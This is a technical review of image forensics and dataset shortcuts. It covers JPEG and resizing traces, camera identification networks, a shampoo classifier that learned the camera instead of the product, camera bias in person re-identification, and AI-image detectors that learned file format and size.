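A picture that someone downloads, edits and saves has usually gone through JPEG compression at least twice. Suppose the first compression used a step of 10 for a certain coefficient, and the second used a step of 7. After the first, the coefficient can only be a multiple of 10. The second encoder divides these multiples by 7 and rounds:

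| Value after the first compression | Divided by 7 | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.86 | 3 |
| 30 | 4.29 | 4 |
| 40 | 5.71 | 6 |
| 50 | 7.14 | 7 |
| 60 | 8.57 | 9 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 |

No value leads to 2, 5 or 8. The pattern repeats every ten numbers, so 12, 15 and 18 are missing as well. A histogram of the stored numbers would have no such regular gaps if the picture had been compressed only once, with a step of 7. The gaps therefore reveal the earlier compression, and their positions indicate its step size.

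Real histograms are slightly less clean, because the program rounds the pixels to whole numbers between the two compressions. In a greyscale picture, this typically shifts a coefficient by about 0.3. A coefficient of 10 needs a shift of only 0.5 to land in bin 2, and about 4% of the coefficients with that value do. Landing in bin 5 would require a shift of 1.5, so that bin stays practically empty.

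In the reverse order, with a step of 7 followed by a step of 10, three bins in every seven receive two of the possible values and the others receive one, which produces regular peaks rather than gaps. Two compressions with the same table on the same grid produce neither. Cropping between the compressions shifts the grid and changes the pattern. Verdoliva describes separate tests for aligned and shifted grids.

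Forensic analysts mainly use these patterns to find forgeries, since the histogram of a pasted object often lacks the gaps found in the rest of the picture. The same histograms can also reveal a difference between the classes of a training set. If one class came straight from cameras and the other from a website that recompresses uploads, only the second class's histograms would have the gaps.

### Resizing

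Enlarging a picture creates new pixels from old ones, much as demosaicing does. Using linear interpolation to double the length of a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 16 gives 10, 15, 20, 18, 16. Every second pixel is exactly the average of its neighbours, so the prediction errors again alternate.

The period depends on the scale factor. Enlarging by 4/3 places the new pixels at positions 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 of the old row. The pixel at 0.75 takes a quarter of its value from the first old pixel and three quarters from the second, and the pixel at 1.5 takes half each from the second and third. At position 3, the new pixel coincides with an old one again, so the pattern of weights repeats every four pixels. The scale factor cannot be determined from the period alone, because enlarging by 4 or shrinking to 4/5 of the original size also gives a period of four.

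Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed how to detect such correlations automatically in any part of a picture. They demonstrated the method on uncompressed pictures and minimally compressed JPEGs. Stronger compression interferes by removing fine detail and adding its own pattern, which repeats every eight pixels.

When someone shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 for a training set, each new pixel replaces a block of old ones about 18 wide and 18 high. Some programs average the whole block, which gives a smooth picture. Others use only the few pixels nearest to the new position, which leaves jagged edges and more noise. This difference can identify the resizing program even when the periodic correlations are too faint to detect.

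### Networks that recognise cameras

Recent phones add processing that no outsider can fully describe. Researchers therefore train neural networks on pictures from known cameras so that the networks learn the differences. *Beyond PRNU* lists several early results, including a network by Bondi and colleagues that distinguished 18 camera models with 93% accuracy from patches of only 64 × 64 pixels. Another, by Yao and colleagues, reached nearly 100% on 25 models.

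Networks of this type recognise models much better than individual devices. One network recognised brands and models well but achieved only 45.81% accuracy when the test included several devices of the same model. This suggests that it relied mostly on the processing those devices share.

The scene is the main obstacle, because it is far stronger than any trace and may itself differ between cameras. Many designs therefore remove most of it before the network starts to learn. A recent example comes from Elharrouss, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *PDC-ViT*. An ordinary convolutional layer multiplies the pixels x in a small window by learned weights w and adds the results. Their version applies the weights to differences between pairs of neighbouring pixels:

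y = Σ wₙ · (xₙ − x′ₙ)

All the differences are zero in an evenly coloured area, whatever its colour, so the layer responds to small variations between neighbouring pixels. It calculates some differences around a ring of pixels and others outwards from the centre. A transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of its input to each other, then assigns the picture to a camera.

The network's accuracy was 94.30% on VISION, 94.22% on Socrates, 92.29% on QUFVD and 84% on Daxing, all public collections of pictures or videos from known cameras. These are among the strongest results of 2025 for learned camera identification. But the network chooses from a fixed list of cameras, so it needs labelled examples from each one. It will also assign a picture from any other camera to one on the list unless someone adds a way to reject it.

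Accuracy on the standard collections can also be misleading. *Deep Learning Methods and Advancements in Digital Image Forensics* (Berthet, 2022) tested existing methods under three increasingly strict protocols. Under the strictest protocol, the best methods of the time could not recognise cameras in a difficult setting.

Networks do not always beat simpler methods. In *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification*, Ozaman (2025) compared three approaches on four phones. A classifier using the mean and variance of the cosine coefficients was right for 90% of the test pictures, one using sensor noise for 71%, and a small network for 29%. But the percentages imply a test set of only about 21 pictures, and the scenes also influence the coefficients, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

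### Fingerprints for unknown cameras

Noiseprint avoids the fixed list. It outputs a noise residual the same size as the picture, in which the scene is faint and the traces of the camera model are strong. Cozzolino and Verdoliva started with a network trained for denoising, which already separated noise from content. They had no examples of the desired output to train it on, because nobody knows what a pure camera-model trace looks like. Instead, they trained it on 48 × 48 pixel patches to produce similar residuals for patches from the same model and different residuals for patches from different models.

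Two patches must also come from the same position in the frame to count as similar. The colour mosaic and the JPEG grid repeat at fixed intervals, so patches from one camera can contain the same pattern at different offsets, and averaging over these offsets would blur the trace.

Each training step uses 200 patches in 50 groups of four, where a group shares both model and position. If dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the residuals of patches i and j, the network assigns each possible partner j of patch i a probability:

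pᵢ(j) = exp(−dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ)

The sum runs over all the other patches k. The error for patch i is the negative logarithm of the total probability of its three true partners:

Lᵢ = −log Σⱼ pᵢ(j)

If all residuals are equally far apart, the three partners have a combined probability of 3/199, and the error is about 4.2. The error falls to zero when their combined probability is 1. Another term in the error favors traces that spread over many frequencies, so that the traces of different models can differ in more ways.

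The training data came from 125 cameras of 70 models and 19 brands, with 25 of the cameras set aside for validation. Cozzolino and Verdoliva trained a separate network for each JPEG quality factor because compression strongly affects the result. A trained network can process pictures from cameras that were not in its training data.

Cozzolino and Verdoliva tested camera identification only briefly, with two devices each of three models. They averaged 100 residuals per device to make a reference, then assigned 128 × 128 crops of other pictures to the closest reference. Noiseprint identified the model correctly every time, against 77% for the sensor fingerprint. The sensor fingerprint was better at identifying the exact device, with 70% against 62%. Choosing at random between two devices of the right model would give 50%, so Noiseprint may also contain some information about the device. Cozzolino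 and Verdoliva could not explain this. Three models are far too few to estimate Noiseprint's accuracy on a large collection.

Most of the evidence for Noiseprint comes from forgery detection, where a pasted region shows up as a break in the pattern. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.403 over nine collections, compared with 0.365 for the next best method. Strongly textured areas cause errors because regular textures leak into the residual and resemble another camera's trace. Very small pictures contain too little data, and compression, resizing and blurring weaken the trace.

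Mareen, Vanden Bussche and colleagues (2022), in *Comprint*, applied the same idea to compression history. They converted 1,000 uncompressed photographs to greyscale, reduced them to 200 × 200 pixels and cut out patches. They compressed each patch with one of 19 settings (ten standard quality factors and nine Photoshop tables). They then trained a network to give similar outputs for patches with the same setting and different outputs for patches with different settings. The network's output is a compression fingerprint, which a second program turns into a map of regions with different compression histories.

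Mareen and colleagues scored these maps with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are forged with the share of forged pixels that are marked. A perfect map scores 1. Across five collections, Comprint averaged 0.527, Noiseprint 0.549, and a combination of the two 0.592. The gain suggests the two fingerprints contain partly different information, one about the camera and the other about the compression. All three would probably do worse in practice, because the evaluation used the threshold that gave the highest score and accepted maps with the forged and genuine regions swapped.

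Comprint's performance depends heavily on the compression settings used in training. When it was trained without the Photoshop tables, its F1 on one collection fell from 0.763 to 0.526. It was also trained only on patches compressed once, whereas pictures from the web have often been compressed several times.

### A signal that survives at 224 pixels

All of these methods work best on pictures close to their original size. *Beyond PRNU* tested pictures reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image models. The reduction removed the sensor fingerprint. Average match scores for five devices ranged from 1,095 to 17,674 before the reduction and from 1.2 to 2.0 after it. A match requires a score of 50.

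A network with 101 layers nevertheless learned to tell the devices apart. It turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a simpler classifier used these to identify the device. Training used three quarters of each device's pictures, about 140 to 190, and testing used the rest. For pairs of phones or cameras of the same model, accuracy was between 95.2% and 98%. It was 99.6% for five Xiaomi phones of one model and 99.2% for 16 phones of six models. Strong JPEG compression before the reduction had little effect on accuracy, which was still about 96% on three of the pairs at quality 20.

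The study attributes this to a new device fingerprint in the coarser detail of the picture, but one of its experiments raises doubts. It also tested the network on patches built from pixels taken at random positions, which destroys every spatial pattern, and the network still achieved 84% to 86% on the pairs. Such a patch retains little more than the picture's mix of colours and brightness. Two phones of the same model may reproduce colours slightly differently, but their owners may also have photographed different things in different light. Dividing the pictures at random does not separate these explanations, so the network may have learned differences in subject and lighting rather than differences between the phones. In either case, an image model could still use the signal as a shortcut.

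The study also retrained six earlier networks on the reduced pictures, and they did much worse. It concludes that these networks depend on the sensor fingerprint. But two of them may have failed to train, because they scored exactly 50% on each pair and 6.25% on the 16 phones, which is what a network scores if it gives the same answer for every picture.

### Which traces survive

The table shows how well forensic methods can still detect each trace after the two most common preparation steps. Most traces have no measurement at 224 pixels, so it is unknown whether they disappear at that size.

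| Trace or method | Source it identifies | After resizing to 224 pixels | After recompression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fingerprint (PRNU) | One device | Lost: match scores of 1.2 to 2.0, threshold 50 | Weaker, but usable at the quality cameras normally use |
| Demosaicing pattern | Camera model or interpolation algorithm | No measurement found | Probably weak: 0.453 on uncompressed pictures, 0.072 on different pictures at JPEG quality 95 |
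| JPEG header, including quantisation tables | Camera model or program | Replaced when the file is saved | Replaced when the file is saved |
| Gaps and peaks from double compression | Earlier compression setting | No measurement found | Created by the second compression; absent if both use the same table and grid |
| Periodic correlations from resizing | Resizing step | No measurement found | Detectable after minimal compression |
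| PDC-ViT | Cameras in its training set | No measurement found | No measurement found |
| Noiseprint | Camera model | Resizing weakens it; no measurement found at 224 pixels | Weaker; no measurement of the loss found |
| Comprint | Compression setting | No measurement found | No controlled measurement found |
| Signal in coarser detail | One device, or what its owner photographed | 95.2% to 99.6% accuracy | About 96% at quality 20, compressed before resizing |

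## A classifier that recognised the camera instead of the product

Forensic researchers train networks to recognise cameras, but a network can also learn this by accident. This happened in a project on counterfeit shampoo that Durham University ran with the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *Machine Learning Advances for Practical Problems in Computer Vision* (Jackson, 2020) describes the task as telling genuine bottles from fakes by tiny differences in the batch code on the underside. Human experts are right only about 60% of the time. The pictures of the two kinds of bottle came from different cameras, and the network learned to recognise the camera.

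In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020), Jackson, Bonner and colleagues reproduced the failure under controlled conditions. They collected 3,090 pictures of batch codes on bottles from two manufacturers, taken with an iPhone and with Huawei, Samsung, Redmi and Vivo phones. Four people (five, according to Jackson's thesis) took the pictures in one room under controlled lighting. Each photographed both manufacturers' bottles equally often and used every phone equally often, so neither the lighting nor a photographer's habits could reveal the manufacturer. The pictures measure 1024 × 1024 pixels and show little except the code.

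### Three training sets and one test set

From this collection, Jackson and colleagues made three training sets:

- Balanced contains both manufacturers' bottles photographed with all five phones.
- Partial contains both manufacturers' bottles, but only the iPhone and Samsung pictures.
- Disjoint contains the first manufacturer's bottles photographed with the iPhone and the Samsung, and the second manufacturer's bottles photographed with the Huawei and the Redmi.

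Every test used the same random tenth of the collection in which each phone had photographed both manufacturers' products equally often. A network that had learned the differences in printing should get nearly all of these pictures right, while one that recognised only the phone would give the same answer for every picture from a given phone and so get half of them right.

Partial controls for the amount of training data. Partial and Disjoint each include four of the ten possible combinations of five phones and two manufacturers, so the two sets are about the same size. If a network does well after training on Partial but badly after training on Disjoint, a shortage of pictures cannot be the reason.

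Jackson and colleagues trained five standard networks that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. The table gives the share of test pictures that each network assigned to the right manufacturer, averaged over four training runs.

| Training set | ResNet34 | ResNet101 | InceptionV3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.979 |
| Partial | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.893 | 0.945 |
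| Disjoint | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.556 |

The results for each phone confirm the explanation. After training on Disjoint, ResNet34 assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to the first manufacturer, and almost every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second. For the Vivo, which was not in the training set, its answers were mixed and 54% were correct. With only about 60 pictures, that is no better than guessing. If the network had also learned something about the printing, its accuracy on the Vivo should have been higher. The phone being unfamiliar does not by itself explain the low accuracy, because the network trained on Partial did well on all three phones that were not in its training set.

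The camera also seems to have been easier to learn than the manufacturer. When Jackson and colleagues trained ResNet34 to name the phone, it improved faster than when they trained it to name the manufacturer, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the phone. But in Disjoint the phone completely determines the label, so the experiment does not show how much a network would rely on the phone if phone and label were only correlated, as in most real datasets.

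### What gave the phone away

Jackson and colleagues then tried to find out whether the networks used colour, lens distortion, chromatic aberration, the sensor fingerprint (PRNU) or the phone's own image processing. They altered the pictures in several ways and trained the networks to name the phone each time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Pictures | ResNet34 | ResNet101 | InceptionV3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
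|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.998 | 0.945 | 0.974 |
| Randomised colours | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.768 | 0.883 |
| Black-and-white masks | 0.229 | 0.186 | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.384 |
| Crops of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.948 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| Trained on left halves, tested on right halves | 0.992 | 0.889 | 0.999 | 0.818 | 0.851 |

Randomly changing the hue, saturation, contrast and brightness of the training pictures broke any link between a phone and its typical colours. Three of the networks still identified the phone at least 99% of the time, so they did not need those colours. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for AlexNet and 9 for VGG16. Both networks receive pictures reduced to 224 × 224 pixels, and colour probably helped them because less fine detail was left. Greyscale pictures gave about the same accuracies as randomised colours. This is also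 evidence against chromatic aberration as the cue, since greyscale pictures have no coloured fringes.

**Lens distortion.** Jackson and colleagues made the masks by turning each pixel black or white according to how it compared with the average of its surroundings, which left little except the printed dots. Lens distortion would shift the dots, so a network that relied on it should still have recognised the phone from the masks. Most of the networks did little better than guessing, and Jackson and colleagues consider lens distortion largely ruled out.

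The masks alone are weak evidence for that. VGG16 was still right almost twice as often as chance, so the masks kept some information about the phone. The networks also failed to distinguish the manufacturers using the masks, which suggests that the masks had lost a lot of useful detail, perhaps including small shifts of the dots. The crops are better evidence. A crop of 32 × 32 pixels is a thousandth of the picture, too small for lens distortion to be noticeable, yet the networks identified the phone for 67% to 95% of the crops. On average, they were equally accurate in all parts of the picture, and they often identified the phone from blank plastic. Fine texture is the obvious explanation, although the crops kept their colours, so a slight tint may have helped.

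The sensor fingerprint is very unlikely to have been the main signal. Each pixel has its own gain error, so a network that had memorised the fingerprint in the left half of the frame could not use it to identify the phone from the right half. ResNet34 still identified the phone correctly for 99.2% of the right halves. AlexNet and VGG16 also recognised the phones from 224 × 224 pixel images, a size at which *Beyond PRNU* later found no usable fingerprint.

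By elimination, Jackson and colleagues consider the phones' own processing, such as sharpening and compression, the most likely cause. They do not regard this as conclusive, because they did not fully know how the cameras worked. The argument also requires that they considered every possible cause, but no test removed differences in lens sharpness or in the amount of random noise, which would be visible in small crops too. If there was only one phone of each type, the signal could even come from the individual phones. Ozaman acknowledges the same limit in his own test of four phones, where he could not separate the device from the model because he had only one unit of each.

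Even if a network can identify the phone that took a picture, it may not use that information to choose a manufacturer. Most of these tests show what a network can do without a certain trace, but a network that can do without colour may still use it when it is available. In one experiment, Jackson and colleagues examined the manufacturer classifiers directly by computing tiny changes to a picture that made ResNet34 switch its answer from the second manufacturer to the first. For the network trained on Balanced, the changes were concentrated around the batch code and other visible features, such as the seam in the plastic. For the one trained on Disjoint, they formed pink and green bands in blank areas. The network trained on Disjoint therefore responded to patterns unrelated to the printing, but the bands do not show which processing step produced those patterns.

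### Colour fringes from the lens

In an earlier case, Doersch and colleagues did identify the trace. They had trained a network to work out the relative position of two patches from a photograph, and found that it sometimes used chromatic aberration. They first noticed this when they checked which patches the network treated as similar. Some of the matches showed unrelated things but came from the same part of the frame and had similar colour fringes.

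In some cameras, the green part of the image is slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. If it is 0.1% smaller, the green part of an edge 1,000 pixels from the centre shifts inwards by one pixel, and that of an edge 100 pixels from the centre by only a tenth of a pixel. The direction of the resulting colour fringe therefore shows which way the centre of the picture lies, and its width shows how far away it is.

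Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. One removes the difference between green and magenta from each pixel p, a list of its red, green and blue values:

p′ = p − (a·p / a·a)·a, with a = (−1, 2, −1)

For a slightly green pixel (100, 120, 100), a·p is 40 and a·a is 6. Subtracting 40/6 times a gives about (106.7, 106.7, 106.7), a neutral grey. The other remedy replaces two of the three colour channels, chosen at random for each patch, with faint noise, so that the network has no second channel to compare. Both remedies worked about equally well, and the networks evidently learned something useful about objects. After further training to detect objects, they scored 45.7 and 46.3 out of 100, against 39.8 for a similar network that had not learned from patches first.

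Both remedies also discard real colour information. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes a gentler remedy, which separates colour from lightness and blurs only the colour. This weakens the fringes but keeps broad areas of colour and all the detail in the lightness.

Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, used the same shortcut deliberately, to detect whether someone had cropped a photograph. Their network assigned small patches to one of 16 positions in the frame and was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. To find out what it relied on, they exaggerated individual lens effects in 3,500 test photographs. The network became considerably more accurate when they shrank the green channel further or darkened the corners. Because the photographs were otherwise the same, this is direct evidence that the network used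 both effects. Removing colour would therefore not hide a patch's position completely, since the dark corners would remain.

### Changing only the processing

A similar experiment with a phone's processing is harder, because manufacturers don't give access to all of it. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) approximated one in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and had each phone photograph the same images. This kept the content nearly constant, which is also the purpose of the PairCams photographs that Ramos and colleagues use to test vision encoders. The same network, MobileNetV2, classified all the photographs, with similar accuracy for every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14% to 17% of the images, it was right with at least one phone's photograph and wrong with another's.

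Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time, starting from raw files saved by the iPhone and the Samsung. When they converted the files with both Photoshop and ImageMagick, the network was right on one version and wrong on the other for 14.1% of the pictures. Its answers were right at some settings and wrong at others for 7.6% of pictures across three levels of JPEG quality, and for 9.7% across four file formats. Running the network on different phones with identical files made almost no difference. Processing can therefore change a classifier's answer even when the scene, lens and sensor are the same, which makes the explanation by Jackson and colleagues more plausible.

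But the reverse test gave a weaker result. When Cidon and colleagues converted the raw files from both phones with the same program, disagreements between the phones fell by only 11.5% on average. If the phones' processing had caused most of the disagreements, a shared conversion should have removed many more. They suspect that the raw files had already gone through some processing. Differences in lenses and sensors could also have played a part, as could chance, since even two photographs that one Samsung took a second apart could produce different answers. The study measures only how sensitive a network is to the camera. Nobody had linked cameras to labels in its training data, so the errors need not come from a shortcut.

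Further training helped more. After ordinary training on Samsung photographs, the classifier still gave disagreeing results on 7.2% of images. The rate fell to 3.9% when Cidon and colleagues paired each Samsung photograph with an iPhone photograph of the same image and penalised differences between the classifier's representations of the two. With only ten iPhone photographs per class, the rate was 4.2%.

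### Cameras in person re-identification

Person re-identification means finding pictures of the same person across several cameras, such as those in a building's surveillance system. A network converts each picture into a representation, and the system returns the pictures whose representations are closest to the target person's. If pictures from the same camera have representations that are too similar, the system returns pictures of strangers who passed that camera.

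Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, measured this bias in seven networks. They grouped similar representations and calculated how much a picture's group revealed about its camera, on a scale from 0 to 100. As a baseline, they calculated the score that a perfect grouping by person would get, because people may appear on some cameras more than others. All seven networks exceeded this baseline on three datasets that they had not trained on. On PersonX, one of the three, the baseline was 0.0 and the networks scored between 2.8 and 20.6.

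A simple correction reduced the bias without retraining. For each camera c, Song and colleagues calculated the mean m and standard deviation σ of all its representations, and then adjusted each representation f:

f′ = (f − m) / σ

On the Market-1501 dataset, this raised one network's search score from 53.6 to 62.3 out of 100. In a separate test, most of the gain came from subtracting the mean. Changing the camera therefore seems to shift the representations of different people in roughly the same direction.

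"Camera" has a broader meaning here than in the shampoo experiment. A surveillance camera usually stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, viewing angle and lighting as well as any acquisition traces. In one test, correcting for the camera raised the search score from 68.3 to 76.2, and correcting for whether a person faced forwards, backwards or sideways raised it almost as much, to 75.0. The pictures in PersonX are computer-generated, so a physical sensor or lens cannot explain the bias there.

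Song and colleagues also built five training sets of equal size that differed in the maximum number of cameras per person. Performance fell as that number decreased, and it fell sharply when each person appeared on only one camera. In that case, as in Disjoint, anything typical of the camera helps to predict the label. But the training set also has no second view of anyone, which would make the task harder even without a shortcut.

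Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Many re-identification networks train without identity labels. They group similar pictures, treat each group as one person, train on those groups and repeat. If the first groups partly reflect which camera took each picture, the network trains on that mistake. To imitate this, Song and colleagues took 7,500 pictures of 500 people from three cameras and split some people into three false identities, either by camera or at random. At the same label accuracy, splitting by camera always produced the worse network. Random splits with 91.9% accurate labels gave better results than camera splits with 93.8%. The pictures were the same, so the difference came from the link between the wrong labels and the cameras.

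They then corrected the representations before grouping and discarded every group whose pictures all came from one camera. This raised one existing method's search score on MSMT17, a difficult dataset, from 29.8 to 49.1.

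## Detectors of generated images that learned file format and size

A detector of AI-generated images learns from a collection of photographs and a collection of generated pictures. The photographs usually come from the web as JPEGs of many sizes. The program that generates the pictures typically saves them as PNGs, a format that loses no detail, in one of a few fixed sizes. The label then coincides with the file's format and size, as it did with the phones in the shampoo experiment. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six widely used datasets. In all six, the generated pictures were PNGs and most or all of the photographs had gone through JPEG compression. One dataset stored its photographs as PNGs too, but most had once been JPEGs and still carried traces of the compression.

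### Compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes

Grommelt and colleagues examined GenImage, one of the largest such datasets, to find out whether detectors use this difference. It contains the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, and about as many pictures from eight generators. Seven are diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. The eighth, BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of model. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's pictures and test it on all eight. ResNet50, a standard image network, was almost perfect on the generator it was trained on but poor on many of the others.

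Most ImageNet photographs are JPEGs of quality 96. When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test pictures, the detectors began to classify generated pictures as real. Even at quality 95, average accuracy was only 53.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The detectors may have learned to treat compression as a sign that an image is real, or compression may have erased the traces they used to recognise a generator. Either would produce the same errors, so this result doesn't show which happened.

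Photographs resolve the ambiguity because they contain no generator traces to erase. Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed face photographs from FFHQ, compressed them, and gave them to the detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney:

| JPEG quality | Photographs called real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed (PNG) | 80.45% |
| 95 | 94.84% |
| 90 | 98.93% |
| 80 | 99.95% |
| 70 | 99.99% |
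| 60 | 100% |

Only the compression changed, so this is direct evidence that the detector relied on it. The detector shrinks its input to 224 × 224 pixels, so some effect of JPEG compression survives at that size. The detector also used other cues, since one that had learned only compression would have classified every uncompressed photograph as generated.

### How size gives the label away

A network that resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels can still detect the original dimensions from the traces of resizing. A typical ImageNet photograph, about 450 pixels wide, shrinks by half. A 256-pixel picture from the generator GLIDE shrinks by only an eighth, and a 128-pixel picture from BigGAN is enlarged.

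Grommelt and colleagues measured how well detectors recognised photographs of different sizes. They used detectors trained on pictures with matched compression, because the original detectors classified nearly all JPEG photographs as real, whatever their size. The detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated pictures in their training data. The BigGAN detector, for example, erred mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because its 512-pixel training pictures were about as large as most of the photographs.

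Photographs of different sizes may also differ in content or origin, so Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, studied the effect of size by resizing the same pictures. Three of the six detectors they tested, all from other research groups, tended to rate enlarged pictures as more likely to be generated.

### Rebuilding the training data

Grommelt and colleagues then removed the differences in format and size from the training data. They kept only photographs of JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. To match sizes, they used only the three generators with 512-pixel output (two versions of Stable Diffusion, and Wukong) and photographs measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side. They also balanced the subjects and cropped every image to 450 pixels before shrinking it. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

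Average accuracy across the eight generators nevertheless rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Matching compression alone had improved accuracy only marginally, so most of the gain came with the size matching and the other changes made at that stage. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the new detectors were tested on generated images compressed to quality 96, whereas the old ones seem to have been tested on the original PNGs, which still contained the shortcut they had learned.

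However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy on images from Wukong, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. Their earlier accuracy on Wukong had therefore depended partly on image size.

Many developers instead compress training pictures at random qualities. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this makes the two classes overlap more but still leaves a difference between them. The photographs go through JPEG compression twice and the generated pictures once, and double compression leaves its own traces. A detector trained on their rebuilt dataset could still learn to distinguish the style of ImageNet from that of LAION, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion.

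### Mismatches that remain

In many evaluations, the photographs and the generated pictures still differ in file format. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 current test sets. In eight of them, the share of JPEGs was more than 50 percentage points higher among the photographs than among the generated pictures.

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) also uses JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments. When retrained only on PNGs, its detector still performed well on both PNG and JPEG versions of the test pictures. This makes it less likely that the detector relies on file type, though a PNG can contain pixels that were once compressed as JPEGs. Ricker and colleagues had to exclude the Adobe Firefly pictures from Synthbuster, a supposedly uncompressed dataset, because the PNG files contained JPEG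 images.

Real and generated images can also differ in their compression settings when every file is a JPEG. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 faces, all 1024 × 1024 JPEGs. Half were FFHQ photographs and half came from StyleGAN, a GAN trained on FFHQ. After a reviewer's question, they inspected 250 files from each class. All the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated faces shared another. The step sizes totalled 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces, so the photographs were much more strongly compressed. A program could sort these files using only their headers.

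The best detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces. On a second collection, which consisted of 80 screenshots, no detector's performance was distinguishable from chance. The detectors may have lost a compression cue, but the screenshots also showed different subjects and included pictures from newer generators. Singh and colleagues did not re-encode both classes of faces identically and test again, which they acknowledge could have separated these explanations.

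Mismatched file formats can make compression appear to improve a detector's performance. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited methods that use existing networks without further training. One method, modelled on the detector AEROBLADE, passes a picture through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses it into a compact code and rebuilds it. The method assumes that generated pictures change less than photographs. On 1,500 GenImage pictures, one version's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after JPEG compression at quality 50.

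Zhou and Wang then re-encoded every picture at quality 95 and repeated the test. This time the score rose only from 0.749 to 0.760, half the earlier rise, and almost all of the increase came from BigGAN. The format mismatch therefore accounts for about half of a small effect. Without strong compression, the mismatch had hardly influenced the scores, which changed by at most 0.010 for any method in the audit.

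Re-encoding matches only the last processing step of each file, since the photographs have then been compressed twice and the fakes once. The same limitation probably applies to the benchmark in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), which saves every picture with the same JPEG routine and quantisation tables.

### When legitimate and false cues overlap

Ricker and colleagues point out that a detector of generated images, unlike a network that recognises cows, cannot safely ignore compression. Good fakes look like photographs, so the detector has to rely on faint traces of the camera or the generator, and compression and resizing alter the same fine detail.

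Image generators and JPEG compression can leave traces at exactly the same frequencies. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) averaged the frequency spectra of noise residuals from 1,000 pictures for each of many generators. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, first produce a small code and then enlarge it into a picture. Enlarging by a factor of 8 left peaks at multiples of 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, where the eight-pixel JPEG grid also produces peaks. A filter that removed the compression peaks would also remove the generator's. Strong compression completely hid the pattern that Stable Diffusion leaves.

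Some generators reproduce JPEG traces. Corvi and colleagues examined two diffusion models trained on LSUN Bedroom, whose photographs were all JPEGs of quality 75. The generated images had never been compressed, but they contained the same 8 × 8 pattern as the photographs. Models of the same two types trained on ImageNet, where the pattern is barely visible, did not produce it.

A detector that treats the JPEG grid as a sign of a real photograph would tend to accept these generated bedrooms, while one that treats it as a sign of this generator would reject ordinary JPEGs. Only a difference between the true grid and its imitation would be a reliable cue. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on GenImage may have learned such a difference, which might explain why their shortcut transferred poorly between generators. They did not test this, and Corvi and colleagues analysed the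 patterns without running a detector on them.

DIRE, a detector that compares a picture with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it, may have learned to rely on file format. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested it against photographs from six collections. Its average AUC was at least 0.997 with JPEG photographs from COCO, ImageNet and LAION, but 0.397 and 0.455 with the uncompressed photographs of FFHQ and RAISE. For pictures from DALL·E 2, its AUC was 0.999 against COCO and 0.447 against RAISE.

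The exception was LSUN, where DIRE's AUC was only 0.534 even though the photographs are also JPEGs. The fakes in that comparison came from generators trained on LSUN, which may have copied its JPEG traces and left DIRE no difference to detect. The collections also differed in content and picture size, so the cause is uncertain.

### Telling bias from lost evidence

Ricker and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes a biased detector from one that compression merely makes less certain. A detector gives each picture a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). They compress the pictures at several levels l and record the average change in score for photographs, Δ_R(l), and for generated pictures, Δ_F(l). The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) is the average over the levels of:

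|Δ_R(l) + Δ_F(l)|

Suppose a detector gives photographs a score of 0.1 and fakes a score of 0.9. If compression moves these scores to 0.3 and 0.7, the detector has only become less certain. The changes cancel, so the ATS is 0. If compression moves them to 0 and 0.4 instead, the changes add up to −0.6, so the ATS is 0.6 and the shift is towards "real".

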